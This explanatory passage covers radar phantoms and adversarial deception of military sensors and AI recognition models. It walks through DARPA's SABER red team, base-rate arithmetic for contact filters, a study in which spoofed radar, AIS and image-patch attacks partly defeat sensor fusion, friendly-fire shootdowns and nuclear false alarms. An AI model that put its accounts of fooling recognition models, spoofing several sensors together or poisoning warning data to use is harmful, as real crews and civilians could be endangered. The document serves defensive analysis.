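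DefenseScoop (2024) reported in March that the programme was due to wind down that fiscal year and had passed some tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. A DARPA official said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise. Neither account gives a measured result for a radar or a weapon, so the programme's testing equipment is better documented than its defences.

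A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. When DARPA announced the programme, it said that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". According to DARPA, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, also said there was no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in use.

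AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, describes a plan with four months of preparation, then nine months with four exercises. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that continues the work and includes field tests.

SABER may not produce much evidence about radar. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) mentions cameras and laser scanners on the ground vehicle, and ordinary and thermal cameras on the aircraft, but no radar. But the red team must consider effects on several sensors, so its results could help show whether a second sensor provides a separate check.

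### Why a good filter still passes many phantoms

Suppose 1,000 contacts appear during an attack, 50 of them real and 950 phantoms. A filter passes 95 per cent of the real objects and 5 per cent of the phantoms. On average, 47.5 real objects and 47.5 phantoms get through, so half of the remaining contacts are false. This happens even though the filter classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly, because phantoms outnumbered real objects 19 to 1.

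A defender can respond by making the filter stricter. The table shows the effect, assuming the filter scores each contact and the scores of real objects and phantoms follow separate bell curves of equal width.

| Phantoms passed (%) | Real objects passed (%) | Surviving phantoms | Surviving real objects | Real objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 | 99 | 159 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 95 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
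| 1 | 83 | 9.5 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 58 | 1 | 29 | 21 |

Cutting the number of phantoms that pass the filter from 47.5 to about one raises the number of missed attackers from 2.5 to 21. A better filter would ease this trade-off by moving the two curves apart, though better phantoms would bring them closer again. If the filter performed only as well as the *TriScore* detector did on unfamiliar images, it would pass 475 phantoms along with the 47.5 real objects.

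The results also depend on the mix of contacts, which the deceiver partly controls. Over Ukraine, roughly 60 per cent of Russian drones have been armed types. Out of every 1,000 drones there, the 95 per cent filter would pass 570 armed drones and 20 decoys, and dismiss 30 armed drones. With so few decoys, the missed drones would matter more than the wasted shots, and a commander with cheap interceptors might reasonably choose to shoot at everything. Electronic phantoms can shift the mix much further, because once a jammer is in place, another false target costs far less than another decoy.

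### When a second sensor helps

Combining sensors, often called sensor fusion, can let far fewer phantoms through than a single filter. Suppose an infrared sensor is as accurate as the radar filter, and the defender engages only contacts that pass both tests. If the sensors' errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of the 950 phantoms pass both, which is about 2.4. But only 0.95 × 0.95, or 90 per cent, of the real objects pass, so the number of missed attackers nearly doubles, from 2.5 to 4.9. A defender who engaged anything that passed either test would miss almost no attackers but let 93 phantoms through.

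The low figure of 2.4 phantoms depends on independence. The general rule is

P(both fooled) = P(radar fooled) × P(infrared fooled, given that the radar is fooled)

If 5 per cent of the 47.5 phantoms that pass the radar check also pass the infrared check, about 2.4 remain. At 40 per cent, 19 remain, and at 100 per cent all 47.5 do, so the infrared sensor adds nothing. A decoy with a strong reflector and a hot engine raises this percentage because one object can pass both checks. Feeding both sensors into a single recognition model may also raise it, since one adversarial signature might then change the combined result.

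*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) shows how much this matters, using data recorded at sea from an uncrewed vessel's radar, camera and AIS receiver. AIS is the system ships use to broadcast their identity, position and size. A separate network examined each source, and the fused system raised or lowered its confidence in a contact depending on whether the sources agreed. The researchers then inserted false contacts into the recordings. The table gives the average confidence in those contacts, from 0 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance).

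| Attack | Without fusion | With fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch in the camera image only | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| One spoofed radar or AIS signal | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Three spoofed signals | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Five spoofed signals | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Image changes optimised to fool the radar and AIS networks together | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Fusion rejected the false contact completely when only one source was affected. It helped much less against several false signals, probably because a false radar contact and a false AIS message could then confirm each other. Ordinary image compression did better than fusion against the optimised changes, lowering average confidence to 0.33, but its results were less consistent. Walter and colleagues also warn that compression can erase small, distant vessels.

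In red-team tests, they found the same weakness in a basic version of the system. Well-placed false AIS messages could fool it when combined with a real buoy that showed up on radar and camera. They therefore added a check that compares the ship's declared size with the size of the radar contact, so a deceiver must also produce an echo that matches the declared size.

A military system couldn't copy this approach directly. Much of its success against the camera patch probably came from the lack of a matching AIS or radar contact, but an attacking warship has good reason to switch off its AIS transmitter. A stealthy aircraft may also appear on only one sensor, so a rule that discards unconfirmed contacts would discard it along with the phantoms.

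## Accidents when weapons fire on false or misread contacts

Systems that combine several sensors still accept some phantoms as real and mislabel some real objects. A weapon may therefore fire at nothing, or at a real object that the crew or system has misidentified, such as an airliner or a friendly jet. A crew may also hold fire against a real attacker because too many earlier alarms were false.

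Official investigators have reconstructed several such accidents in detail and found neither false radar signals from an enemy nor machine learning in any of them. Very little is public about the most recent accidents.

| Case | What the crew or system took the contact for | What was there | Deception | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Pips, 1943 | Japanese ships | No ships | None | None |
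| HMS Sheffield, 1982 | A false alarm | Argentine jets | None | None |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An Iranian fighter | An airliner | None found | None |
| Patriot, March 2003 | A missile that homes on radars | A British Tornado | None found | None |
| Patriot, April 2003 | A ballistic missile | A US F/A-18 | None found | None |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship missiles | Two US F/A-18s | None reported | None reported |
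| Kuwait, March 2026 | Not published | Three US F-15Es | None reported | None reported |
| Strait of Hormuz, December 2026 | Not published | A US F-16 | None reported | None reported |

### How a phantom can cause each failure

Firing at a phantom wastes missiles. To save ammunition, a crew may fire once, check whether the contact is still there, and fire again if it is. But no missile can destroy a phantom, so the crew may keep firing at it. Each miss does make it more likely that the contact is a phantom. If the crew initially thinks a contact is equally likely to be real or a phantom, and one missile destroys a real target 80 per cent of the time, the probability of a phantom rises to 83 per cent after one miss and 96 per cent after two. A jammer could hide this evidence by switching the phantom off as the missile arrives, which would look like a hit.

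A missile fired at a phantom target may also endanger real aircraft. Some missiles switch on their own small radar near the end of the flight. If that radar finds nothing at the predicted point, the missile may fly on until it destroys itself, runs out of energy or locks on to something else. At a distance of 10 kilometres, a missile radar that searches 5 degrees to either side covers a circle about 1,750 metres across, and the missile could lock on to any aircraft inside it. A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second that destroys itself 15 seconds after passing the phantom travels 15 kilometres beyond it.

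When a defender fires at a phantom, all the debris that falls to the ground comes from its own missile, and the deceiver can influence where it lands by choosing where the phantom appears. Real interceptions also drop debris, but in the course of stopping an attack.

A phantom can also lead a weapon to hit the wrong object if the tracker confuses the phantom's track with a real one. Suppose the crew has judged a phantom hostile, and it crosses the path of a friendly aircraft and then disappears. The tracker may add the aircraft's next contact to the phantom's track, which would label the aircraft hostile.

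Repeated false alarms can also teach operators to hold fire, though this habit takes longer to develop. If 19 of the last 20 alarms were false, an operator who dismissed all of them would have been right 95 per cent of the time and would have missed the only attack. Something like this happened in the Falklands war. On 4 May 1982, the British destroyer HMS Glasgow detected the radar of approaching Argentine jets and warned the fleet. Air-defence controllers on the carrier HMS Invincible had already dealt with several false alarms and judged this to be another. Minutes later an Exocet missile hit HMS Sheffield, killing 20 of her crew. False alarms were only one of the causes, as Sheffield was also using a satellite link that interfered with her own warning receiver.

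### The Battle of the Pips

In late July 1943, American warships were blockading Kiska, an Aleutian island that Japan had occupied. One night, the radars on several ships picked up a group of contacts about 15 miles away. The battleships and cruisers fired more than 1,000 heavy shells in about half an hour. Nobody fired back, and a search after daybreak found no wreckage.

The Navy attributed the contacts to mountains on islands 100 miles or more away. A radar can show a distant object as nearby if it sends its next pulse before the echo from the last one returns. An echo from 160 kilometres away takes about 1,067 microseconds to return. If the radar sends a pulse every 900 microseconds, it matches the echo to the later pulse, measures a delay of only 167 microseconds and places the mountain 25 kilometres away. Brian Garfield, a historian of the Aleutian campaign, later thought the contacts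 were more likely flocks of migrating seabirds.

Several of the larger ships detected the contacts, but the cruiser San Francisco and the destroyers did not. The agreement among the larger ships was weak evidence, because radars in roughly the same place can produce the same error for the same reason, but it must have seemed like confirmation at the time.

After the shelling, the American ships withdrew to refuel and rearm, which let a Japanese squadron come in through the fog on 28 July and evacuate the garrison of more than 5,000 men. The false contacts helped the Japanese as a deliberate deception would have, although the Japanese had not caused them.

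### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines a radar with computers that track contacts and control the ship's missiles. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded. The crew remembered an F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code.

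The fighter label probably came from an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An operator reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment set to the airport's range after the Airbus took off, so that it picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The airliner didn't answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that it couldn't receive.

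The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and his ship was fighting the gunboats at the same time. The console displayed altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew interpreted the system's data.

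A better radar or recognition model might have made little difference, because the correct information was already on board. It would have helped only if it had led the crew to doubt the F-14 identification after someone had stated it.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that classifies contacts by fixed rules and can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two allied aircraft within two weeks.

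On 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery identified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions. The Patriot crew's display showed a missile coming straight at their radar. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British board of inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, because the designers had based them on weapons from around the world rather than on Iraq's. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the system to reclassify it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) adds two causes from the inquiries: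 the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and the battery lacked a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shootdown. The British board found that the crew lacked communications equipment, which left them with a poorer picture of nearby air traffic.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the jet had been mistaken for an Iraqi missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives a different account in *Army of None* (2018). He writes that the display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. In his account, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired as soon as they were because it was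 in automatic mode. The missiles then hit White's jet.

If Scharre is right, this is the closest any of these cases comes to a death caused by firing at a phantom target. The Patriot radars would have created the phantom themselves, and the missiles fired at it would have hit a real aircraft on the way. If CENTCOM is right, the aircraft was simply misidentified, as the Tornado was.

In a review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks during the main month of the war. A system that mistook one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile would have raised about four false alarms, in addition to alarms for the nine real attacks. The board recommended giving operators more control over what the system did.

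### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had answered American air strikes with drones and anti-ship missiles. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier when the Gettysburg's crew mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at both within about a minute. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. According to Navy findings released in December 2025 and described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target and exploded in the water. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

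Several safeguards failed together. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists them:

- The ship's IFF system, which should have identified the jets as friendly, was not working, and the sailors on duty did not know.
- Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had repeatedly dropped out.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and only restored it shortly before firing.
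- The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The crew also believed that all the carrier's aircraft had landed, and they had labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown". An aircrew radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain, an officer on the strike group's staff, did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes later.

The investigation still held the Gettysburg's captain responsible, because the available information was enough to show that the decision to fire was wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

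The fault in how IFF worked with Aegis affected more than one ship. A senior officer quoted by TWZ said it existed "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis deficiencies. An opponent who knew about the fault could have timed an attack to exploit it, though nothing in the published findings suggests the Houthis did.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

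On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived.

CENTCOM did not say what kind of weapon hit the three US F-15Es. New Lines Magazine thought a Patriot missile was the most likely cause and used the case to warn about AI in weapons, but gave no evidence that AI had played a part. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* instead suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed a report that a single F/A-18 fired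 three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) had presented the fighter account as fact. However, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the jets as destroyed by friendly fire without naming a shooter or a cause. No investigation result appears to have been published since.

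A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the missiles were probably heat-seekers fired from behind, since everyone had ejected safely. If so, a false radar signature could have misled the Kuwaiti pilot about what the jets were, but it could not have guided the missiles.

The former pilot also said that someone who gets no friendly IFF reply should go and look at the aircraft. That check can also fail, as it did in 1994, when American fighter pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. Abraham (2026) notes in *Iran war* that a later review found failures of command, communication and coordination as well as identification.

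Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected and was soon in good condition. Two days later, CENTCOM preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). An unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), but it is unclear whether anything hit it (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Officials have not explained how the mistake happened or identified the other aircraft, and the full investigation is continuing.

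The Pentagon announced on 6 December that it would use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". Its definition covers only "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units", according to *Pentagon Drops Term 'Friendly Fire' After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026). Firing at an empty sea or at an airliner would therefore not count.

### Whether an attacker could cause such accidents

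Crews in several of these cases treated the lack of a friendly reply as evidence of an enemy, which is risky when most aircraft in the area are friendly. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile one, close to the ratio in Iraq in 2003, and IFF fails on 2 per cent of the friendly flights. There would be 80 friendly flights that fail to reply for every hostile one. A missing reply would make an aircraft about 50 times more likely to be hostile, but it would still very probably be friendly.

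An attacker could make this problem worse without creating a phantom, by jamming IFF or the data network so that many more friendly aircraft fail to identify themselves. This is easier than forging a convincing signature because the jamming only has to block a reply. It can also alert the defenders, if they notice it. The Gettysburg's crew did not know that their IFF was faulty, so a failure that goes unnoticed might be more dangerous than an obvious one.

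Attackers can create time pressure just as easily. The Houthis did it with real drones and missiles, and so did Iran before both of the 2026 incidents. Phantoms could add to the pressure at lower cost, especially if they appeared as friendly aircraft were returning to base. Attackers would have much less control over whether a particular accident followed, because they would have to know where the friendly aircraft were and place a phantom close enough to one for the tracker or a missile to confuse the two.

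Russia accused Israel of arranging such an accident in September 2018, when Syrian air defences firing at Israeli jets shot down a Russian Il-20 surveillance plane, killing 15 people. Russia said that the Israeli pilots had used the plane as cover and that the missile had homed in on it because it reflected far more radar energy than the fighters. If so, the deception relied on a real radar echo rather than a fake one. Israel denied that its jets had hidden behind the plane.

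These accidents are weak evidence of how often such errors occur, because investigators study the shots that hit something, and a missile fired at a phantom over the sea may never appear in a public report. Two Patriot shootdowns in about 41,000 flights is a low rate, even though the consequences were terrible. That rate occurred without deception, and an opponent who found a reliable way to trigger the same error could raise it.

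Machine learning might have helped in some of these cases. A recognition model trained on the right examples might have distinguished a Tornado from an anti-radiation missile better than Patriot's broad rules did. But a model trained on the wrong mix of threats could make the same mistake, and adversarial signatures could also fool it.

A mistaken shootdown can also help the attacker later, because commanders may tell crews to wait for firmer identification. Waiting protects friendly aircraft but gives a real missile more time to arrive. A missile flying at 300 metres per second travels 6 kilometres during 20 seconds of extra checking.

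## How a phantom attack could escalate a crisis

None of the mistaken shootdowns described so far started a war. They still worry people who study inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through acts that their authors did not expect to widen it. For a phantom target to cause this, five things have to happen:

1. A crew, a commander or a weapon system accepts the phantom as real.
2. The response is fast or automatic, so nobody checks first.
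3. The response hits or alarms someone real.
4. That party takes it as deliberate.
5. Nobody corrects the mistake before the other side retaliates.

Each of these five steps is plausible, but all of them have to happen in the same incident. If each had an even chance once the earlier ones had occurred, about 3 per cent of phantoms would lead to the whole sequence. In a tense crisis the chances could be much higher, because crews expect an attack and governments expect the worst of each other.

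### The Gulf of Tonkin

The best-documented case of false contacts leading to a wider war comes from Vietnam. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack. Robert Hanyok, then a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), reconstructed that night in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* and concluded that there was no second attack.

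The destroyers received an intelligence warning of an imminent attack before they made their first radar contacts. Navy pilots sent to one contact could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats. Then a new contact appeared 9,800 yards from the Maddox, approached at nearly 40 knots, and turned away at 6,200 yards. The Maddox's crew interpreted the turn as a torpedo launch, although North Vietnamese boats were supposed to launch from within 1,000 yards.

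Both ships opened fire and swerved to avoid torpedoes. As they turned, their rudders reflected the noise of their own propellers, and sonar operators mistook the sound for more torpedoes, eventually reporting more than two dozen. The ships' response to the first false contact thus produced apparent evidence of further attacks. Most of the radar contacts lasted only a few sweeps, but the Turner Joy fired over 300 rounds at them. The U.S. Navy's *USS Maddox Report of Tonkin Gulf Action of 4 Aug 1964* estimated that the Turner Joy had sunk two boats and crippled a third. According to Hanyok, North Vietnam's navy was busy salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

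The United States had time to correct the error before it retaliated. After the shooting ended, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, reported "many doubts" within an hour, but President Lyndon Johnson still approved air strikes within three hours. American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese naval bases the next day. Congress then passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave Johnson wide authority to fight in South-East Asia.

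Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the strikes going ahead on the radar evidence alone. Washington was persuaded by an intercepted message that appeared to be a North Vietnamese report on the battle, but the NSA had joined two unrelated messages into one translation. The radar and the intercepts seemed to confirm each other, but neither was an independent check, because the first intercept had led the crews to expect an attack and NSA staff later selected intercepts that supported the Navy's claim. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a reply to Hanyok, accepts that he strengthened the case against a second attack.

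The incident is weaker evidence that a phantom attack could escalate a crisis quickly, because no weapon fired automatically and officials had hours to consider the doubts. Johnson was also running for re-election against Barry Goldwater, who favoured a harder line, and some historians suspect that he wanted an opportunity to ask Congress for the resolution. If so, the false contacts gave him that opportunity but were not his main reason for escalating.

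### Which premises machine learning strengthens

Machine learning could make a phantom more or less likely to be believed. Adversarial signatures might make phantoms more convincing, though the evidence for this comes from simulations, while learned filters might reject more of them. In a 2018 RAND study, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn reported that many experts feared an opponent could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs.

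AI's clearest effect is on speed. Fixed rules already let Phalanx and Patriot fire automatically, but only against a narrow set of threats. Learned models could extend automatic fire to situations too varied for such rules. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI-guided weapon that patrols a border, mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

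Whether a shot at a phantom target hits someone depends mostly on who is nearby, and machine learning changes that very little. Machine learning's effect on how the other side interprets the shot is harder to predict. A government could say its weapon had been deceived, and a rival that knew such deception was possible might believe it. But a government that had attacked on purpose could say the same. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), a study of AI in nuclear command, raised the related concern that an attacker who poisoned the data used by algorithms could cause either inadvertent escalation or paralysis. This is expert judgement from interviews, panels and a table-top exercise rather than a measured effect.

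Machine learning could also make mistakes slower to correct. Engineers can usually find which fixed rule caused a system to fire, but they have more trouble explaining why a neural network gave a contact a high score. A phantom also leaves no wreckage for investigators to examine. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests an agreement under which countries would share information about incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Such an agreement would help most if officials could share the information within minutes, before anyone had retaliated.

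### Four routes to a wider conflict

The same phantom could lead to a wider conflict in several ways, and each route depends on different people or systems making a mistake.

| Route | Who or what has to be fooled | How the conflict widens | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local shot hits a third party | One crew or weapon | The victim's government retaliates | Governments often choose a lesser response |
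| Two automated forces react to each other | One side's weapons | The other side's weapons answer a real shot | Many automated weapons only defend |
| A third party plants phantoms | One or both rivals | The rivals blame each other | The planter has to stay hidden |
| False signals enter nuclear early warning | A nuclear state's warning system and staff | A launch, or an alert that frightens a rival | Different kinds of sensor have to agree |

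The first route requires a victim whose government is willing to fight. The American jets lost in 2024 and 2026 were apparently shot down by their own side or an ally, so there was no rival to retaliate. Iran called the 1988 destruction of its airliner deliberate, but about two weeks later it accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. After losing its Il-20 in 2018, Russia blamed Israel and sent Syria better air-defence missiles. Both governments blamed a rival for many deaths but decided against a direct attack, which suggests that the five premises leave out a step. The injured government must also decide that retaliation is worth the risk.

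When two automated forces face each other, a single phantom can start an exchange of real fire. Once one side fires at the phantom, the other detects a real missile, so better defences against false signatures would not stop it from firing back. If each force fires 30 seconds after detecting the other's last shot, and the commanders need ten minutes to reach each other and agree to stop, the two forces could fire 20 shots between them in that time.

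This exchange requires weapons that attack the source of a shot. A Phalanx gun fires at an incoming missile, not at the ship that launched it, so two ships defended only by such guns would not keep attacking each other. The risk grows if armed forces let weapons strike the other side's launchers, radars or drones without separate approval. Horowitz also describes how fast conventional attacks could indirectly raise the nuclear danger, because leaders who fear defeat before they have time to decide may let local commanders use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch them on warning of an attack.

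A third party that wanted two rivals to fight would have a harder task. A jammer's false targets usually appear in its own direction, so the third party would have to transmit from somewhere that made the intended culprit look responsible, and other receivers might locate it. A phantom does no damage itself, so the plan would work only if the defender fired and hit something the other rival cares about. There appears to be no public case of anyone starting a fight this way, though Horowitz mentions third parties among those who might spoof a nuclear early-warning model.

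### How early warning differs from air defence

An air-defence crew may have to identify a contact using only one radar and the lack of a friendly transponder reply. American nuclear warning staff compare radar data with data from satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. A radar phantom produces no heat, so an attacker would also have to fool the satellites or break into the computers that combine the data.

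Staff at several command posts also confer before anyone recommends a response. According to a declassified 1980 background paper published by the National Security Archive, duty officers quickly dismissed many events in these conferences. A few lasted long enough, or looked serious enough, that bomber crews went on alert or started their engines.

Warning time depends on the weapon and the sensor. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack, while the missile-warning radars of the early 1960s gave about 15. A system that detected launches from submarines near the American coast gave only three to seven minutes.

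Detecting the missiles, reporting them and conferring take up much of the warning time. In 1979, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The captain of the Vincennes had a similar amount of time, 3 minutes and 40 seconds.

A ship that waits too long to fire may be sunk. But a country whose nuclear submarines can survive a first strike has much less reason to act on a doubtful warning, because it can still retaliate after the first explosions.

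### The false nuclear alarms

| Alarm | Where the false warning came from | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| October 1960, United States | A radar in Greenland detected echoes from the moon | Officers soon recognised the mistake |
| November 1979, United States | Test software sent a simulated attack to live displays | Satellites and radars detected no missiles |
| June 1980, United States | A faulty chip probably put false numbers into routine messages | The sensors showed nothing unusual |
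| September 1983, Soviet Union | A satellite warning system reported American missiles | The duty officer judged it a malfunction |

Only the 1960 alarm began with a misleading radar return. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to come back, so a radar can match it to a later pulse and place the moon far too close. The Navy blamed the same error for the contacts off Kiska. The 1979 and 1980 alarms are closer to cases of corrupted data than to phantom targets, because the sensors worked properly and the false information entered afterwards.

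The alarm of 9 November 1979 went furthest. Displays at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

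Accounts differ on the details. The National Security Archive, in a later posting, puts the number of missiles at 1,400 and says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data did not confirm the attack. It adds in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that some officials were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

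Even so, ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, without him on board. Such precautions can alarm a rival even if no one fires. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger", though he may have learned of it only from the press. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own. A US defence official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

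In 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch when a Soviet satellite system reported an attack by five American missiles. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. He based his judgement on how an American attack would probably begin, which the satellites could not measure.

### Whether these safeguards survive automation

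Staff stopped most of these alarms because they could check the warning against other sensors and someone was prepared to doubt it. Automation need not remove the sensor check, but engineers could weaken it by feeding radar and satellite data into one model and showing officers only the combined result. A fault in that model could then produce a false warning, as the test software did in 1979, and officers would have no separate reading to check it against. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues more generally that complex, entangled networks increase the potential for inadvertent escalation.

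Horowitz warns that a country that fully trusted an early-warning model might employ fewer watch officers or remove them from the decision altogether. Those who remained might be slower to suspect an error than Petrov was. The model would also have to be trained on simulated attacks, because no large dataset of real nuclear attacks exists.

People were not a perfect safeguard either. After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts but promised that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. The political scientist Scott Sagan, however, argued that the alarms could have turned out worse during a serious crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

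Horowitz also argues that AI could help, because a model that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Armed forces also have strong reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons. US policy in 2022 required a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use them, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control their use.

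He expects countries to take fewer risks with automation if they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Vulnerable powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to take them. Such a country may also have no warning satellites, and so no second kind of sensor to check a phantom on its radar.

### The case that deception prevents war

Geist, a researcher at RAND, draws a more hopeful conclusion about nuclear war in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He thinks AI will do more to help a country hide its mobile missiles and submarines than to help a rival find them. Many analysts fear that AI will sort through so much sensor data that the rival could find and destroy them all.

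Lin (2025) gives his reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Some of the data will be wrong, and a computer can't reliably work out what to ignore from that same data. Combining more data also takes more computation, and in the worst cases the required time grows faster than anyone can add computing power. The hiding side can also respond with decoys and jamming, and can test them against its own forces, which it knows better than the attacker does.

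Suppose a country has 50 mobile missile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average 2.5 launchers survive, and the attacker has about an 8 per cent chance of destroying all 50. If decoys and false signatures cut the chance of destroying each launcher to 80 per cent, ten survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all falls to about one in 70,000. A leader who understood these odds would have little reason to order a first strike.

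Lin notes that the argument about computation applies only to the worst cases, which a commander may never face, and that an approximate answer can be much easier to compute than a perfect one. In their RAND study, Geist and Lohn warned that the perceived potential of AI could affect stability whether or not the capability existed. A government that wrongly thought its missiles were easy to find might be tempted to use them early.

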